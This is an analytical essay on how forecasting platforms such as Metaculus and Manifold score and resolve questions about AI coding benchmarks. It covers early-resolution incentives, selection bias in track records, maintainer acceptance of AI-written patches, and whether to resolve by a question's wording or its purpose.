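Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is scheduled to be open. In an example from its documentation, someone first forecasts 40% on the second day of a five-day question, then raises this to 70% on the third day and 80% on the fifth. If the answer is Yes, the daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27. A correct forecast therefore adds more to the score the earlier it is made, and one made on the last day adds little.

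If the question resolves early, every remaining day counts as zero. Suppose Ada forecasts 80% and Ben forecasts 30% on the earlier example, a question open throughout 2026 about whether a system will reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified. It resolves Yes on 7 April, after 96 of 365 days. Ada's Baseline score is 67.8 × 96/365 = 17.8, and Ben's is −19.4.

A distant closing date makes the effect much larger. Metaculus' real question on the 90% score was scheduled to run for 13,609 days, and Claude Mythos Preview passed 90% after 557 of them, or about 4%. Someone who held the highest Baseline score for a date question, 183, every day until April 2026 would end up with about 7.5 points. If the question had been due to close at the end of 2027, they would have received about 86.

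People who were right often find this unfair, and Metaculus's documentation has a section explaining why their scores are so small. Its example is a question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can't resolve No before 2030. If the days after a landing didn't count, forecasters could start near 100% and lower their forecasts later. They would get an excellent score if someone landed early, and if no one landed, they would have plenty of time to make up for their early overestimates.

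### What forecasters gain by exaggerating early

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, calculated how far forecasters should exaggerate if a site doesn't count the days left after a question resolves early. At the time, two forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, averaged Brier scores only over the time a question had been open.

In one of their examples, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. Otherwise it won't happen, and the question resolves No after a year. Everyone can safely forecast 0% after the two weeks, so only the first forecast, r, matters. If the event happens, those two weeks are the whole question. If it doesn't, they are 2/52 of it. The expected Brier score is:

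0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²

It is lowest when r = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 0.74. A forecaster who believes 10% should say 74%.

The annulment formula gives the same number. An early mistake counts only 1/26 as much if the answer is No as it does if the answer is Yes, so the forecaster should act as if a question that would otherwise resolve No had a 25/26 chance of being annulled.

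Sempere and Lawsen also describe an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and give 99.86% as the best forecast. They seem to have entered 1% as 1 instead of 0.01. With the correct input, their formula gives about 88%, which is still far above 1%.

The gain from exaggerating forecasts is smaller when the event is more likely or can happen at any time. If an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through and can't happen later, the best early forecast is 75%, which improves the expected Brier score from 0.168 to 0.15 compared with forecasting 60%. In another example, an event has a 25% chance of happening at noon each day. Raising the first forecast from 68% to 75%, and exaggerating the later ones in a similar way, improves the score only from 0.193 to 0.182. Benchmark thresholds are more like the second example, because a laboratory can release a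 model on almost any day.

There is some evidence of such exaggeration in real forecasts. Good Judgment Open asked whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would stop being prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021, and Sempere and Lawsen judged the early forecasts far too high. One question can't establish the cause, and forecasters may have misread Thai politics. Sempere and Lawsen didn't think anyone was exaggerating on purpose. People can learn the habit from their scores, or those who already have it can rise to the top of the rankings.

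Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, said it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the problem during a US government forecasting tournament, but other participants voted against changing the rule. The company's professional forecasters used a separate site with a proper rule.

The remedy is to set the weight of each day in advance. In the two-week example, the first forecast then has a weight of 2/52 whether the event happens or not, and the best report is 10%. Metaculus already did this. Its *New scoring system* (2016) announced a method that rewarded people for being right for as long as possible and fixed a concern about early resolutions.

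Some forecasters would prefer Metaculus to move the closing date back to just before the event. On the 90% question, this would raise Ada's score from 17.8 to 67.8. Metaculus allows it only if the outcome doesn't depend on when the event happens. A question about a benchmark threshold doesn't qualify, because its outcome depends on whether a system reaches the threshold before the deadline. If an author has written a rule for moving the closing date back into such a question, Metaculus ignores it.

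### Waiting for a No

A proper scoring rule can't make people care about a score they will receive decades later. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on a question about whether the US government would sue a large technology company by January 2025. A Yes would earn many points soon, but a No was years away, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". For such a person, a distant No is almost the same as an annulment. If they care half as much about their score from a distant No as about their score from an early Yes, their best forecast when they believe the probability of Yes is 30% is 46%.

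On Manifold, the delay lowers the value of a No share. Suppose traders want a return of 5% a year and agree that a threshold has a 60% chance of being passed soon. If it isn't, the question will resolve No in ten years. A unit paid in ten years is worth 0.61 now, so a No share is worth 0.4 × 0.61, or about 0.25. These traders would buy No only if the price of Yes were above 0.75, and Yes only if it were below 0.60. At 0.70, they would all think the price is too high, but none of them would have a reason to correct it.

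Manifold reduces this cost by offering traders daily interest-free loans worth 1 to 3% of their positions. Only markets with more than ten traders qualify, and the 95% market had eight in May 2026.

### The effect of substitution

The next table covers the 90% question again, with the author's choices on the day OpenAI abandoned Verified. We assume that Ada and Ben never revise their forecasts of 80% and 30%.

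| Decision on 23 February | Answer | Ada's Baseline score | Ben's Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Verified | Yes, on 7 April | 17.8 | −19.4 |
| Move to Pro, using developers' scores | Yes, on 9 November | 58.0 | −63.0 |
| Move to Pro, using Scale's leaderboard | No, unless a system reaches 90% there by 31 December | −132.2 | 48.5 |
| Annul | None | No score | No score |

Ada scores best if the question's author moves it to SWE-bench Pro and accepts developers' scores. The harder benchmark keeps the question open longer, so Ada collects points on more days without having made a better forecast. If the author uses Scale's leaderboard as the source instead, the same forecast earns a very poor score, and Ben, who was wrong about SWE-bench Verified, scores higher than Ada.

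Ada could reduce the loss by lowering the forecast to 30% on 23 February. If the answer is then No on Scale's leaderboard, Ada's final score is 22.3. The 312 days after the change add 41.5 points, but the first 53 days subtract 19.2, even though Ada's forecast for those days was about Verified and came true.

Replacing only the source is less disruptive. If a resolution source is defunct, obsolete or inadequate, Metaculus tries to find a functional equivalent unless the question says otherwise. A different leaderboard for the same 500 tasks might qualify, but SWE-bench Pro would not, because its tasks are much harder.

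### Selection in track records

Early resolution also affects which forecasts people can judge. Suppose there are 40 questions about when systems will reach various thresholds. Each event is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years, and forecasters know this, so their median forecast for each is five years away. After two years, about eight questions have resolved, all earlier than the median forecast. Someone who looked only at these would conclude that the forecasters had greatly underestimated the pace of progress, even though their forecasts matched the true probabilities.

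*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) names this effect and demonstrates it with Metaculus data. The effect arises because events that happen sooner than expected enter the record immediately, while delayed events are still missing from it.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, cites a July 2021 analysis that had this problem. It covered all 259 AI questions then on Metaculus, 41 of which asked for a date. Only seven of those 41 had resolved. Six of the seven events happened earlier than forecasters had expected, and five happened before the date by which the community had given them a 25% chance of happening.

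To correct for selection, the analysis also covered the questions that were still open. It used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's scheduled life to estimate how likely the question had been to resolve by the time of the analysis.

| Forecast chance of resolving by then | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25 to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50 to 75% | 2 | 1 |
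| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |

Even taking the lowest probability in each range, almost six of the 11 questions with a chance of at least 25% would be expected to resolve, but only four did. The resolved questions alone suggested that forecasters had underestimated AI progress, while the full set suggested that, if anything, they had overestimated it.

The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, and one overdue resolution could change the result. One of the open questions in the last row probably should have resolved already, according to comments on its page. The person who wrote many unresolved AI questions promised to settle up to 40 of them within weeks but hadn't done so 18 months later. Questions can therefore be missing from a track record because of neglect as well as slow progress.

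The analysis found a similar pattern in 41 resolved yes/no questions about whether some development would happen by a deadline. The median forecasts implied about 17 or 18 Yes answers, but only 11 questions resolved Yes. If the forecasts were right and the events unrelated, the chance of 11 or fewer would be about 2.5%. But one AI advance can settle several questions, so the result is less surprising than that figure suggests. Selection probably doesn't explain the shortfall, because early resolutions would have added Yes answers.

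Prieto studied a later Metaculus tournament on AI progress, which the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. The other 42 may have included questions that weren't due yet, were overdue or had been annulled by Metaculus.

Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no general tendency to expect too much or too little. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. In the tournament, they predicted numbers, such as the best score on a given date. That score becomes known on the same day whether it is high or low, so these questions don't favour fast progress in the way that date questions do.

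The 42 questions could still be missing for other reasons. If laboratories stop reporting scores on a benchmark because their models already score near the maximum, a question about the best score may never resolve. Progress would then look slower on the remaining questions than it was, and forecasters would have underestimated it by even more than Prieto found. This is speculative, since it depends on why the questions were missing.

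The forecasts were not very accurate in either direction. About 70% did better than a flat distribution over the allowed range. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions of this type. Scores for numbers and dates can be above zero because they are calculated from the height of the forecast curve instead of a probability. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than usual or attracted less careful forecasts, despite the prize money.

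### Correcting for open questions

Researchers can avoid much of the selection by choosing questions by due date rather than by whether they have resolved. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the study. By this rule, a study in December 2026 should leave out a question on whether a system will reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified before 2062, even though the answer is already known. If no system had reached 90%, the question would still be open and couldn't have been included.

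The rule matters even more for tests of AI forecasters. A language model that knows its questions have all resolved can infer that one with a deadline in 2062 resolved Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that a model could infer the answer this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another.

Leaving out events that resolve early discards real forecasts. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), a study of whether Metaculus forecasters care less about later rewards, excluded 35 events to avoid the bias.

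Another approach is to score questions that are still open. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) adapts methods from medical research, where a study often ends before every patient has had the event it is tracking. Each forecast is scored on what is known so far, which may be only that the event hasn't happened yet. Suppose two people forecast when a model will reach 97.5% on Verified, and none has yet. The first put 75% of their probability on dates before today, and the second put 25% there. Their logarithmic scores use the probability they left for later dates, giving ln 0.25 = −1.39 and ln 0.75 = −0.29, so the second forecaster is ahead for now.

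Metaculus also scores forecasts when an event falls outside a question's range of dates. If the range ends in 2027 and the event hasn't happened by then, the site scores the probability each forecaster gave to "later than 2027". A question writer who chooses a nearer end date therefore gets a result even if progress is slow, and forecasters don't have to wait until the 2060s for their scores.

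## How each choice changes what the question tells its readers

Many people who read a forecasting question never make a forecast, so they aren't scored on it. Some want to know the benchmark score itself, perhaps to follow the competition between laboratories. Others treat the benchmark score as evidence of how much of a software engineer's job AI can do. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model.

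Question writers encourage readers to treat benchmark results as evidence of broader programming ability. The creator of Manifold's 95% market wrote that such a score would mean "approaching or surpassing strong human-engineer performance on day-to-day bug-fixing". The description of Manifold's market on the top score of 2025 lists reasoning about software architecture among the abilities that SWE-bench Verified tests. The web address of Metaculus's question about competition-level problems contains the words "when will computers be competent programmers", although contest problems are a small part of programming.

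*Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question "misaligned" if its wording doesn't cover what the person asking cares about. A misaligned question can still be clear. For example, two people may agree that a model scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified but disagree about whether it fixes bugs as well as a good engineer.

In a small Manifold market, *Benchmark Gap #9*, traders estimate this gap as the number of years between the day a single model beats a set of hard software benchmarks and the day companies stop hiring people as software engineers, in the 2025 sense of the job. The creator will accept a different subset of SWE-bench if one becomes popular. That flexibility does little harm here, because the benchmark only sets the start date of the period being estimated.

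### What a passing patch is worth

Brand and Denain examined the tasks in Verified. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that 39% would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Only three tasks would take more than four hours. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, and new features only 9%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and more than 80% come from five well-known projects.

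The time estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers try four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Still, Brand and Denain concluded that saturation would be strong evidence of one fairly narrow ability, fixing small and medium issues in Python projects without help. It would be much weaker evidence of the ability to design a system, interpret a vague request or work in an unfamiliar private codebase.

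In March 2026 METR published a study that casts doubt on even the narrow conclusion. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the 500 tasks. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch, and they accepted it or requested changes as they would in their normal work.

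Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Those two gaps imply roughly these averages for the five models:

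| Measure | AI patches | Human fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Maintainers would merge | 23% | 68% |
| Maintainers would merge, adjusted | 34% | 100% |

METR reports that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches. By these averages, they rejected about 60%, or about 42% after the adjustment. METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in that adjustment. The adjustment is based on only 47 human fixes, whose true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the adjusted rejection rate could be anywhere from 28% to 51%.

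Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions, but in other cases the patch hadn't fixed the issue or had broken other code. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The results were very similar, so fussiness over small details doesn't explain most of the gap.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the human fixes. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

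Subtracting 24 points from a newer model's score would be a mistake, because the study includes nothing after Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its evidence on the trend is weak. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but among models that set a record when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. *Are LLMs not getting better?* uses METR's merge rates to argue that models had not improved at programming for over a year, but five models are too few to establish that. It concedes that nobody had measured newer models as carefully.

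Merge rates in real projects look higher. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, of which 71.48% were merged. OpenAI's Codex wrote almost two thirds of the 33,596 and had 82.59% of its pull requests merged, compared with 51% for the other four agents combined. These figures are compatible with METR's, because people who use an agent can choose suitable tasks and correct its work before anyone decides whether to merge it.

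Cognition, the company behind Devin, has since built a benchmark, FrontierCode, on the maintainers' standard. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the marking criteria for their own tasks (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, even if it works. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the main set of 100 tasks, compared with 88.6% on Verified. The tasks are also harder, so stricter marking accounts for only part of the difference. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on a harder version that Cognition had since released (Cognition, *FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026).

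A benchmark score can also make AI look less important than it is. Epoch AI found that respondents to the AI Digest survey, who had overestimated the 2025 score on Verified, greatly underestimated the revenue of leading AI companies. Their median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Someone who relied on the disappointing score would have underestimated how quickly businesses were taking up AI.

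### What readers learn from each ending

Suppose a reader comes across a question about 90% on Verified in late 2026 and wants to know how far AI programming has come.

If the resolver followed the original wording, the reader learns that a model passed 90% on 7 April 2026. That is correct and answers the question the forecasters were given. But a reader who knew about OpenAI's audit or METR's study might no longer care about the score, and the answer includes neither.

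An administrator could still add a paragraph on contamination and rejected patches to the question's background section without changing what anyone had forecast. Metaculus resolves questions by their resolution criteria and uses the background section only for context, but it invites people to report misleading statements in it.

Keeping a question's wording doesn't guarantee that scores from different years are comparable. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, and the default graph on its page leaves out results from before the upgrade. The benchmark's name stayed the same, so a reader who compares an old Epoch AI score with a new one could mistake the effect of the better scaffold for progress in the models.

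Moving the question to SWE-bench Pro would have kept it on a benchmark that OpenAI still recommended, at least until July. But suppose the community gave an 80% chance of reaching the threshold on Verified the day before the switch and a 45% chance on Pro the day after. On a chart, this would look like a sudden loss of confidence in AI, even if nobody had changed their mind. A later Yes on Pro wouldn't show whether the 2024 forecasts about Verified had been right.

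Switching to SWE-bench Pro wouldn't have made the question much more representative of a software engineer's job either. Its tasks are larger, but it also relies on hidden tests, and a maintainer might reject a patch that passes them. FrontierCode would have been closer to what many readers want to know, but it wasn't an option in February because Cognition released it in June.

Annulment would have spared readers a Yes that they might misinterpret, but it would also have hidden how well the forecasters did. The last known median on Metaculus's 90% question was only three months too early, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the same community about the next benchmark. After an annulment, the old forecasts stay on the site, but readers have no outcome to judge them against. For example, the page of Metaculus's annulled 97.5% question still displays its only forecast.

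Some people think this loss is minor, because the main value of a prediction market is the changing probability while it is open. In an essay on Manifold, dreev replies that traders will put less work into making the probabilities accurate if they think the market might be cancelled. Future readers would then get worse forecasts, even on markets that resolve normally.

Leaving the question unresolved is the worst outcome for readers. They can't tell whether no model has reached 90% or nobody has checked, and those who trust the page will assume that AI is still below the threshold. A short delay can be worthwhile if the resolver is waiting for better evidence and explains this on the page, but neglected questions have no such explanation.

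### Wording or purpose

Metaculus describes resolution criteria as "akin to a legal contract". If two careful forecasters understand a question differently, one of them may get a poor score through no fault of their own, and the community prediction becomes less useful to readers. Metaculus advises authors to leave "little room for discretion", and it normally rejects questions that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. An administrator can look up a score on Verified in a few minutes, but deciding whether a model is as good as a strong engineer could take months, and people could still disagree about the answer.

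*Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* makes the best case for giving purpose more weight. It argues that forecasters usually want clear rules, but readers want "fidelity with intent". Its example is a question meant to predict COVID-19 cases in early 2020 that ends up predicting how quickly governments made tests available. A SWE-bench question could similarly turn into a forecast of how many public fixes a model has memorized. The essay compares the choice between rules and purpose to accounting, where detailed rules encourage people to look for loopholes, while broad principles work only if the accountants are trustworthy.

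A commenter on the essay replied that uncertainty about resolutions probably does more harm than an occasional answer that misses the point. They had become much less comfortable using Polymarket after it, in their view, changed the criteria of a US election market. A resolver with discretion also has to decide what would satisfy the question's purpose. For SWE-bench Verified, one resolver could enter No because METR's maintainers rejected so many passing patches, while another could enter Yes because most agents' pull requests on GitHub succeed. Requiring maintainers to accept 90% of a model's patches would be unreasonable, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes.

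The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the discussion, the essay's author wrote, "When the wording of a question is clear, the intent shouldn't change the resolution." By that standard, a score of 93.9% resolves the 90% question Yes, whatever people now think of the benchmark. The author would use intent to choose between reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. That would help with Manifold's early markets on "SWE-bench", which are older than the subsets.

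Under this compromise, someone still has to decide which questions are ambiguous. The commenter gave an example of a question that they and its author found completely clear, but another forecaster did not. Barnett's market on OpenAI's next major model had a detailed definition, but traders still disagreed about which model it meant.

The essay also suggests that if a publisher discontinues a source and recommends a replacement, the resolver should normally use the replacement, because the goal is to forecast the world rather than one organization's reporting. This makes sense when a statistics office moves its figures to a new table, but it would have been risky with Verified, because OpenAI soon withdrew its advice to use Pro.

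Strictness also has drawbacks. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* observed that Metaculus questions sometimes resolve against a fairly clear common-sense answer because of a technicality, and also thought that many people wouldn't write questions if they had to be as precise as Metaculus requires. Manifold deals with this partly by expecting creators not to exploit technicalities in their own markets. For instance, the creator of the 95% market shouldn't bet against 2026 and then reject a well-documented score because it appeared in the wrong kind of document.

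For a few important questions, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, one or more named people who choose the answer that best fits the question and its criteria. Forecasters know from the start whose judgement they are predicting. A council could be useful for a question that no single score can settle, such as when AI will do most of an engineer's bug fixing, but it would add little to a question about whether a published percentage is above 90.

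The original wording is the better guide for resolving the questions on SWE-bench Verified. It was clear enough to give an answer, and readers who want to know about software engineering can get the extra evidence from the background section or a new question. Changing the answer to suit them would make the question less useful to readers who wanted the score.

### What an early Yes still tells readers

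Metaculus's 90% question could have stayed open until the end of 2061. Suppose a forecaster gave a median of 2045. Claude Mythos Preview's score shows that this forecast was 19 years too late, and entering the date on the question page would let everyone see the mistake. The forecast was still wrong about the score, even if the benchmark is flawed.

Even if memorization inflated the score, a forecaster who expected no AI to write acceptable fixes until the 2040s would be wrong, because METR's maintainers had accepted patches from models released in 2024 and 2025. The forecaster could still fairly object to treating 93.9% as a measure of programming ability, since memorization may have raised it.

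The real forecasters did much better than this invented one. On the 75% question, the Metaculus community put only 0.1% of its probability on dates after 2060. The distant closing dates show how long the questions could stay open, so citing them as predictions would be unfair.

A real forecast that looks decades too late comes from mathematics, not coding. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reproduces survey forecasts that gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals by 2066. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), written with five months of the year left, mentions news of AI proving dozens of theorems. Its forecaster had decided that a January prediction that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal had clearly failed, but on a closer look found the case "a bit more ambiguous". The survey's date still looks much too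 late, but it is far easier to agree on when a published score passed 90% than on when AI met the survey's standard.

Smaller errors are useful too if they show up early. In mid-January, the same forecaster also made predictions about software engineering. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), the forecaster already considers them much too conservative.
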